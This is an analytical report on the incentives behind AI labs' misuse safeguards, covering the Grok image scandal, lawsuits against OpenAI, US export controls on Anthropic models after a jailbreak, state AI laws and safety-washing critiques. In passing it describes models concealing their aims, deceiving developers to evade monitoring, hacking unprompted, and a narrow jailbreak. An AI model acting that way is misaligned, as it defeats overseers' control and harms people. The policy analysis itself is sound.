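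Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus presents catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents only as possible costs to the company. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed by each. Its entries include a doctor in Poland whose skills declined because he relied on an algorithm, and a content moderator in Kenya whose job was to label traumatic material. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to people who are not investors.

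Not all of Chakravorti's examples count against Anthropic. One is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and nobody would expect an AI lab's prospectus to cover that. But the declining skills are a good example of a harm that the commercial argument doesn't cover. The decline is slow and spread over many workplaces, and no customer is likely to cancel a contract over it. Chakravorti suspects that some of these harms will eventually affect shareholders. Even if he is right, a company that planned only for the next few years would miss them.

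The prospectus suggests that the important division is between visible and hidden harms, and that misuse and misalignment can each cause both kinds. When a model breaks into a stranger's computer, there is a victim, a date and a company to blame, whether a criminal directed the model or it acted on its own. A lab that cared only about sales would pay to prevent either case. It would have much less reason to find out whether a well-behaved model was concealing its aims, and little reason to look for misuse that nobody else was likely to discover.

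### Grok and the price of missing safeguards

Events at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were a hard test of the commercial argument. In late December 2025 its chatbot, Grok, let people on the social network X edit photographs that others had posted there, and many used it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

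These images were easy to trace to xAI because Grok posted them publicly, under its own name, on a network that xAI owned. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations. The European Union later banned "nudification" apps. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government criticised this as turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Within a week, the company said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers.

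There is much less evidence of commercial damage. On 6 January, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. On 12 January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. In February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, above the roughly $230 billion reported for the January fundraising.

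These figures are imperfect measures because investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before the scandal, Musk controlled both sides of the sale to SpaceX, and fines and damages can arrive years after the event. But if customers and investors reliably punished labs for missing safeguards, the effect should have been visible here, because the harm was enormous, public and easy to trace. Pressure from governments is a better explanation than any loss of sales for why xAI changed the product.

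### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may demand more of AI labs than customers do. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

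Most of the alleged harm isn't misuse, since a teenager in distress is not trying to hurt other people. But a lab would use some of the same tools to prevent both, including refusal training and classifiers, so the threat of damages can lead it to fund them. Unlike diffuse harms, these cases have an identifiable victim and, often, a record of what the chatbot wrote.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. If they win on that point, a lab that advertises its safeguards will owe more when those safeguards fail. This could push labs to improve the safeguards or just describe them more cautiously. Being frank about danger also carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A lab's lawyers may therefore want it to say less about safety, which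 would reduce both safety-washing and useful disclosure.

### What business customers and insurers ask for

Ortutay writes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety. But a company buying software usually takes "safe" to mean safe for itself. A bank, for example, wants its data to stay private and its chatbot not to insult customers. It gains almost nothing when a filter stops a stranger from getting help with a pathogen, although it might prefer not to be linked to a supplier whose model gave such help.

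In the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, customers bargained for their own privacy. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the rule's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise that Anthropic retains no data. Customers accepted the monitoring once it no longer threatened their privacy, so their demands changed the safeguard's design but weren't the reason it existed.

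A lab can also lose a very large government customer by restricting its product too much. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Courts have since split over that label, and Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The restrictions in this case were limits in a usage policy rather than filters against criminals.

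Insurance could reward good safeguards, as it does when a homeowner gets a discount for fitting an alarm, but insurers would have to be able to tell good safeguards from bad ones and charge accordingly. Many may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A blanket exclusion applies however good a lab's filters are, so it gives labs no reason to improve them.

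AI labs may be unable to buy insurance against the largest disasters. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. This is a practical example of Shavell's problem. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would insist on precautions against it, but if no insurer will sell the policy, nobody outside the lab has that financial reason to check that the precautions are in place.

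### Vetted access as a product

Vetted access is the clearest case of a safeguard that directly earns money. A lab that considers a model too dangerous for general release can still sell it to customers it has checked. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software and infrastructure. In June 2026 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors including power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a personal blog post.

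Economists call this versioning. Software companies often sell a basic edition with some features switched off, and a full edition to customers who need more. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fit the pattern because they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Restricting the full version makes it scarce and gives the lab's sales staff a reason to talk to the security chiefs of power companies and hospitals, who may go on to buy other products.

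Anthropic's warnings about danger can also help its sales. When it expanded Glasswing, it predicted that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. This was a reasonable warning to give the operator of a water system, but it also gave the operator a reason to sign up with Anthropic at once.

Vetted access is only partly like ordinary versioning. A software company sells the full edition to anyone who pays, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic turn away some willing customers and spend staff time checking the others. A lab that cared only about revenue would have looser checks. Vetted access is probably best understood as a way to recover part of what a restriction costs, which alone makes the restriction much easier to defend in a budget meeting than one that earns nothing.

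### Whether buyers choose safeguards or ability

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company expects to win customers more through capability than through safety. Mills reports that it told investors its success depends in large part on developing the most capable models, and that those capabilities may advance faster than it can develop matching safety measures. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

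Customers' behaviour in the third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence on whether safeguards protect sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in three months, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz thinks it did badly relative to OpenAI. He suggests that users disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable's data storage rule caused trouble, and demand may dip in summer. Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain much of the quarter. This is one commentator's judgement, and it doesn't separate the effects of these causes. But model quality is prominent among them, and the only safeguard he mentions, the data storage rule, put customers off.

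Safeguards may still matter as a minimum that buyers require before they compare suppliers on anything else. People don't choose an airline for its safety record when all airlines seem safe, but they would avoid one that had just had a crash. If AI buyers think the same way, a lab benefits from safeguards good enough to keep it out of the news but gains little from improving them further.

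## The view that safeguards are funded because governments ask for them

xAI changed Grok after governments blocked it and opened investigations, while investors went on paying for it. The political explanation for misuse safeguards starts from cases like this. A government can fine a lab, hold up a launch or order a model off the market, so labs have good reason to pay for the protections officials ask about. If officials ask mainly about misuse, the money will go there.

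### Why officials find misuse easier to grasp

Preventing misuse looks like work that governments already do. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has committed a crime that prosecutors have handled for decades. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise charging people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

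A model that breaks in without anyone's instructions is a harder case, because most serious crimes depend on what a person intended. California's legislators avoided this problem in SB 53, their 2025 AI safety law, by covering unsupervised acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

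Governments also have agencies that know about hacking, pathogens and nuclear material. Trump's order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decide which models are capable enough to need special treatment. No agency has comparable experience with models that conceal their aims, since the first government AI institutes were set up only in 2023. Even the expertise on misuse has shrunk. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the cybersecurity agency CISA, on which the order also relies, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

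An outsider can test for misuse by typing a jailbreak and reading the answer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has run its own tests. To check a model for hidden aims, an official would need far more access, probably including its training records.

In 2025 Britain and the United States both changed the remits of their AI institutes along these lines. In February the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the change would protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

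In June of that year the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone can show to an official over dangers that researchers infer.

The change in Britain was smaller than the new name suggests. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Even so, a budget officer at a lab would have noticed which dangers the two governments put first.

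### What the written rules require

Governments seem to care about more than misuse. Three of their four main rules on AI deal at length with loss of control, which is when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a lab that signs it can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories must also decide whether each risk is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and send the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. They also promise "appropriate resources" for the staff who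 manage these risks, which is about as close as any of the rules comes to governing how a lab spends its money.

The main duties in California's law apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

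| Rule | Misuse | Loss of control | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | A required risk category of its own | Assess, reduce and report each risk before launch |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction | Unsupervised crimes, evading control, risks from the lab's own use of its models | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
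| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | None | Keep such systems off the market |

SB 53 is in some ways stricter about loss of control than about misuse. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step falls outside that part of the definition, however much damage it does. The law also lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater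 risk of catastrophe. A lab would have to report this deception to the state even if it harmed nobody, but would not have to report a jailbreak that produced weapons instructions if no harm had followed.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A lab's own staff are unlikely to build a bomb with its model, so these summaries will mostly concern models that act on their own or undermine the people overseeing them.

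The EU's nudification ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is the clearest case of a law aimed only at misuse. Legislators added it to the AI Act after the Grok scandal, in an amendment that also postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Misuse is easy to legislate against when, as here, a victim can complain and a court can look at the image.

The claim that law favours safeguards against misuse is therefore wrong about what the main laws cover, but more accurate about what compliance costs. California requires a developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to do what it described. For weapons, a developer can describe classifiers, tests and response times, which it must then pay to maintain. For loss of control, it can describe assessments and reports, as Anthropic's policy largely does, and these cost less.

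The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a similar effect in a different way. Its signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", so when one lab publishes a cheaper and stronger filter, the others find it harder to defend a weaker one. Methods for controlling a deceptive model are less developed, so a regulator has less to hold a lab to.

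Enforcement is weak for both dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks a systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes.

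SB 53 may still limit safety-washing. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A lab could break the law by inventing a success rate for its filter, but probably not by publishing a true one and talking about nothing else.

Anthropic's policies provide some evidence of how regulation has changed a lab's paperwork. In December 2025, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. This list closely matches the EU's. Anthropic's voluntary policy already had thresholds covering misaligned models, but none for cyber offence or manipulation. Regulation therefore mostly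 added misuse to Anthropic's formal list, although the company was already studying cyber risks.

### What Washington did in 2026

The US government's direct interventions are much more one-sided than the laws. They began after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. An early draft of Trump's executive order gave the government 90 days to review new models. Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, and the version he signed allows up to 30 days.

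Under the order, agencies design a secret test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". If a model scores above a threshold, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order calls this voluntary and disclaims any power to require licences. The test covers only the danger of cyberattacks. A model that can break into a bank could do so on a criminal's instructions or without being told to, so the test might also catch some dangerous misaligned models, but the order doesn't mention that possibility.

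Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June, after testing it with the government. Someone close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

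The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details. It said officials had only verbally described a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

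*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with the government's, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, but both treated the problem as misuse, and neither suggested that Fable might do harm by itself.

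Outsiders had trouble finding a standard behind the decision. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence of military intelligence use and asked whether freely available models had the same ability. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. It also said the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

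Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to. When members asked who in government had assessed the model, he named CAISI, the renamed institute.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that he did so after Anthropic added more safeguards, including the new classifier against the jailbreak. Cyber Security News (2026) described the other terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department kept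 the right to reimpose the controls.

This episode is the best support for the political explanation, because officials complained about a safeguard and the lab improved it within three weeks. The revenue at stake helps explain the speed. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic 5 percent of its average daily revenue, an invented but modest share, the 19 days would have cost about $86 million, more than 500 times the $150,000 in prizes it paid people to attack its classifiers in the tests of 2024 and 2025.

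The government treated OpenAI similarly, but more gently, before the launch of GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Their concerns ranged from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

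About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. The same post describes the company's misuse safeguards at length. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. Most of this work probably came before the government's request, so the request can't explain it. But the post shows what OpenAI chose to emphasise while Washington was deciding whether to let it launch the model.

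### Licensing without a licence

On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, because the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Kessler's testimony supports both. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

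The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it, whereas a normal licensing system would tell a lab what it had to do to get a licence. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. They therefore can't check whether it now includes loss of control. A lab that has to guess what officials want will probably go by what happened in June, when a better filter got a model back on sale.

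The pressure also falls unevenly across the industry. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models, including advanced Chinese ones. Officials can persuade an American lab to add a classifier because the lab runs the model on its own computers and wants to keep selling access to it. They don't have that leverage over a Chinese developer that has already released its model's weights.

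### Whether the labs write the rules they obey

Much of the influence runs from labs to governments, although the political explanation assumes that governments make demands and labs respond. The major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice before SB 53, as the law's opening findings acknowledge. The law made that practice a duty and let each company set its own thresholds. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In New York, technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act, and the amendments removed its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

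Anthropic has also drafted a bill of its own, which it circulated confidentially in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators of models to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this last part was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

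The test for blocking a model is narrower than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in a June essay. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model if outside assessment found that it posed "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. After what happened later that month, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved. But requiring the risk to be imminent would make it much easier to act against misuse than against misalignment. Officials could bring a court a working jailbreak and evidence that criminals were using it. They would struggle to show that a model with concealed aims was about to cause a catastrophe, and by the time they could, it might be too late to block the model.

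Lobbying doesn't explain everything, since no lab would have designed the withdrawal of its own best model. The timing is a bigger problem for the political explanation. Anthropic deployed its first strong classifiers in May 2025, before the EU had finished its code or California had passed its law. It may have been preparing for rules it expected, or hoping to influence them, but no government had yet required the classifiers.

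## The critics' case that misuse work is safety-washing

Critics who accuse labs of safety-washing think the labs describe their misuse safeguards misleadingly, whatever their reasons for funding them. The critics disagree about what is misleading, and some want opposite remedies.

### Where the word came from

The word "safetywashing" imitates "greenwashing", environmentalists' term for companies making themselves look greener than they are. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, posted that July on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. His main example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. He wrote that Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television ads about it, though he warned that the figures came from a book hostile to the company.

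Scholl thought work used for safety-washing could still be of some use. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do the environment a little good, even if hotels mainly want to save money on water. His only example from AI was a company that trained models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", which had nothing to do with misuse. He objected to presenting work that makes AI more capable as work that makes it safe, so calling filters and refusal training safety-washing stretches his term.

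The term "safety-washing" may be older than Scholl's post. In a comment on the post, the user jacquesthibs remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl replied that he had searched for the term before writing and found little. AI ethics also has a related term, "ethics-washing", and *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) says most people now know it.

Vaintrob (2023) wrote a similar post, *Beware safety-washing*, for the Effective Altruism Forum before noticing Scholl's. She defined safety-washing more broadly, as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. Posts that link to *Safetywashing* include a 2023 discussion of Elon Musk's new AI company and a 2026 attack on outside testing of models.

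Critics who call misuse work safety-washing make three main charges. The first, substitution, is that misuse work substitutes for work on alignment, which nobody has solved. The second, conflation, is that labs present brand safety as protection from catastrophe. The third, licence, is that visible safeguards make a dangerous race look acceptable.

### Substitution

Vaintrob's list of ways to safety-wash begins with "Pick a safety paradigm that is convenient for you, and focus on that". Filters are convenient for the same reasons they are easy to fund. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) similarly suggests that developers may find it easier or cheaper to do work that only appears to help with alignment.

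Some people go further and think misuse hardly matters. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes an argument that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), so everyone will die whoever builds it. On this view there is "little point to worrying about bad actors", because they can't cause anything worse than well-meaning developers will. Ren and colleagues list this among several arguments they call dubious. The argument works only for someone nearly certain that such AI would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent still has to plan for the other 90 percent, in which criminals will have very capable models. Criminals can also do a lot of damage before general intelligence arrives.

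Critics who make the milder version of the charge accept that misuse matters. They say that when people ask a lab about alignment, it talks about its filters, which reassures them about misuse instead.

### Conflation

Vaintrob's list also includes using "safety" to mean other things the public might want from an AI, such as being unbiased and not hateful. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, commented on Scholl's post that he wanted people to say "existential safety" more often when they mean preventing human extinction or something comparably bad.

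Misuse work is prone to this confusion because the same refusal training can stop a chatbot from swearing and from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Suppose a lab announces that its model refuses 98 percent of unsafe requests. If 90 of the 100 test requests were for offensive jokes and 10 were about weapons, the model could score 98 percent by refusing all the joke requests and only eight of the weapons requests. The announcement would be accurate, but a reader who took it as a figure about weapons would be badly misled.

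The charge of safety-washing applies much less to weapons classifiers, because a filter built to catch questions about nerve agents does little to keep a chatbot polite.

One commenter on Vaintrob's post objected that making today's models unbiased and not hateful is highly relevant to safety. The commenter argued that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different approach. Vaintrob accepted the danger but still distinguished, by motive, a developer that reduces sexism in a model because sexism is bad from one that finds AI safety too hard, reduces sexism because that is something it can do, and calls the result AI safety.

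The commenter then described a researcher who thinks the arguments for extinction are flimsy and therefore works on nearer dangers. That researcher is making AI safer, but could still be accused of safety-washing. The same goes for someone at a lab who sincerely believes that terrorists are a bigger threat than misaligned models.

### Licence

Guest and colleagues describe how safety work can do harm by creating a false sense of security. People deciding whether to launch a model may overrate a safeguard that users later jailbreak. A method that works on current models may also lead society to neglect stronger ones, on which it will fail. In a footnote, they add that a safeguard may address one danger while decision-makers overlook another, as when a model refuses to help weaponize viruses but will help with other pathogens. A good misuse filter on a misaligned model would leave a larger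 gap of the same kind.

They even suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not fix its Bing chatbot before releasing it in 2023. Existing methods could probably have made the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, but its bad behaviour alerted many people to the problem without causing much harm.

The critics' most interesting argument is about what they call the "dangerous valley". A developer bears only part of the losses from a catastrophe, so a safeguard may make a model safe enough for the developer to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a model and would lose $10 billion, all it has, in a catastrophe. It therefore launches if the risk is below 10 percent. The public would gain $5 billion from the model and lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so the launch is worthwhile for the public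 only if the risk is below 0.5 percent.

Now suppose that safeguards cut the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent. The model is ten times safer, but the developer launches it only because of the safeguards, and the public takes on an expected loss of $20 billion for a gain of $5 billion. Safeguards that cut the risk to 0.1 percent would have left the public better off. Even modest safeguards would also have done so if the developer had been going to launch the model anyway.

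Labs' own policies allow this problem to arise by making launches conditional on safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on that basis, nobody outside the company could calculate whether the remaining risk was low enough for the public as well as for Anthropic.

Some critics make the licence charge against alignment work as much as against filters. A commenter on Vaintrob's post complained of "existential safety washing", saying that people worried about extinction had been "far too placated by the existence of x-safety teams" at the big AI companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), which attacks outside testing, argues that the safety community's flagship project "ended up helping AI Corporations". One reader replied that this was overstated but agreed that making people more complacent about AI is a real downside. A lab couldn't answer these critics by moving money from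 filters to alignment research, since a famous alignment team might reassure people even more.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race.

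Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that he did not accuse either of faking it. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

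Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports the company's answer to Coxon's warning about superintelligence. A spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and the company pointed to its scaling policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. This looks a good deal like substitution, because much of the answer concerned misuse.

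But the spokesperson also said the world would benefit if the industry had a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models, which does address Coxon's complaint. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that Anthropic mentioned its research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, in its reply to the magazine *WIRED*. And a company trying to hide the alignment problem behind its filters would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to tell the public that it had no plan.

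Mrinank Sharma's earlier departure from Anthropic also complicates the critics' case. Sharma, whose team had built the first Constitutional Classifiers, left in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But Gizmodo reported that in the same letter he counted defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and putting them into production, among his successes. He had doubts about the company but seems to have thought the classifiers were worth building.

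### Critics who think labs advertise danger

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He had reason to, because some sceptics think AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The British politician Darren Jones, who responded to the resignation by calling for an international treaty, noted that some people dismissed the whole debate as "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' share sales.

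These sceptics accuse labs of exaggerating danger, whereas safety-washing means exaggerating safety. A company could profit from both at once, because a model that sounds dangerous may impress buyers, and a strong filter lets them feel responsible about using it.

Coxon is a poor example of the marketing theory. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. The warnings have probably hurt Anthropic, since Washington's interventions began after the company announced how good Mythos Preview was at hacking.

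### The complaint that labs neglect ordinary harms

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue that labs pay too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to the harm their products do in everyday use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subjects. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". They divided credit for joint papers among institutions according to each one's share of the authors.

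Only 4 percent of the companies' papers, and 6 percent of the universities', dealt with the high-risk areas. The companies produced about eight papers on misinformation and nine on medicine. They produced six on how models influence people's behaviour or game their own training, and none of the six covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk, which they call an ideology.

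The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those about improving models, so it doesn't show how labs divide their safety research. The keyword search could also miss relevant work, such as a paper about suicidal users that contained none of the chosen words. The study found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole database. That is weak evidence that labs neglect filters, because the sample left out the safety documents that labs publish with their models, and labs do much of this work without publishing it.

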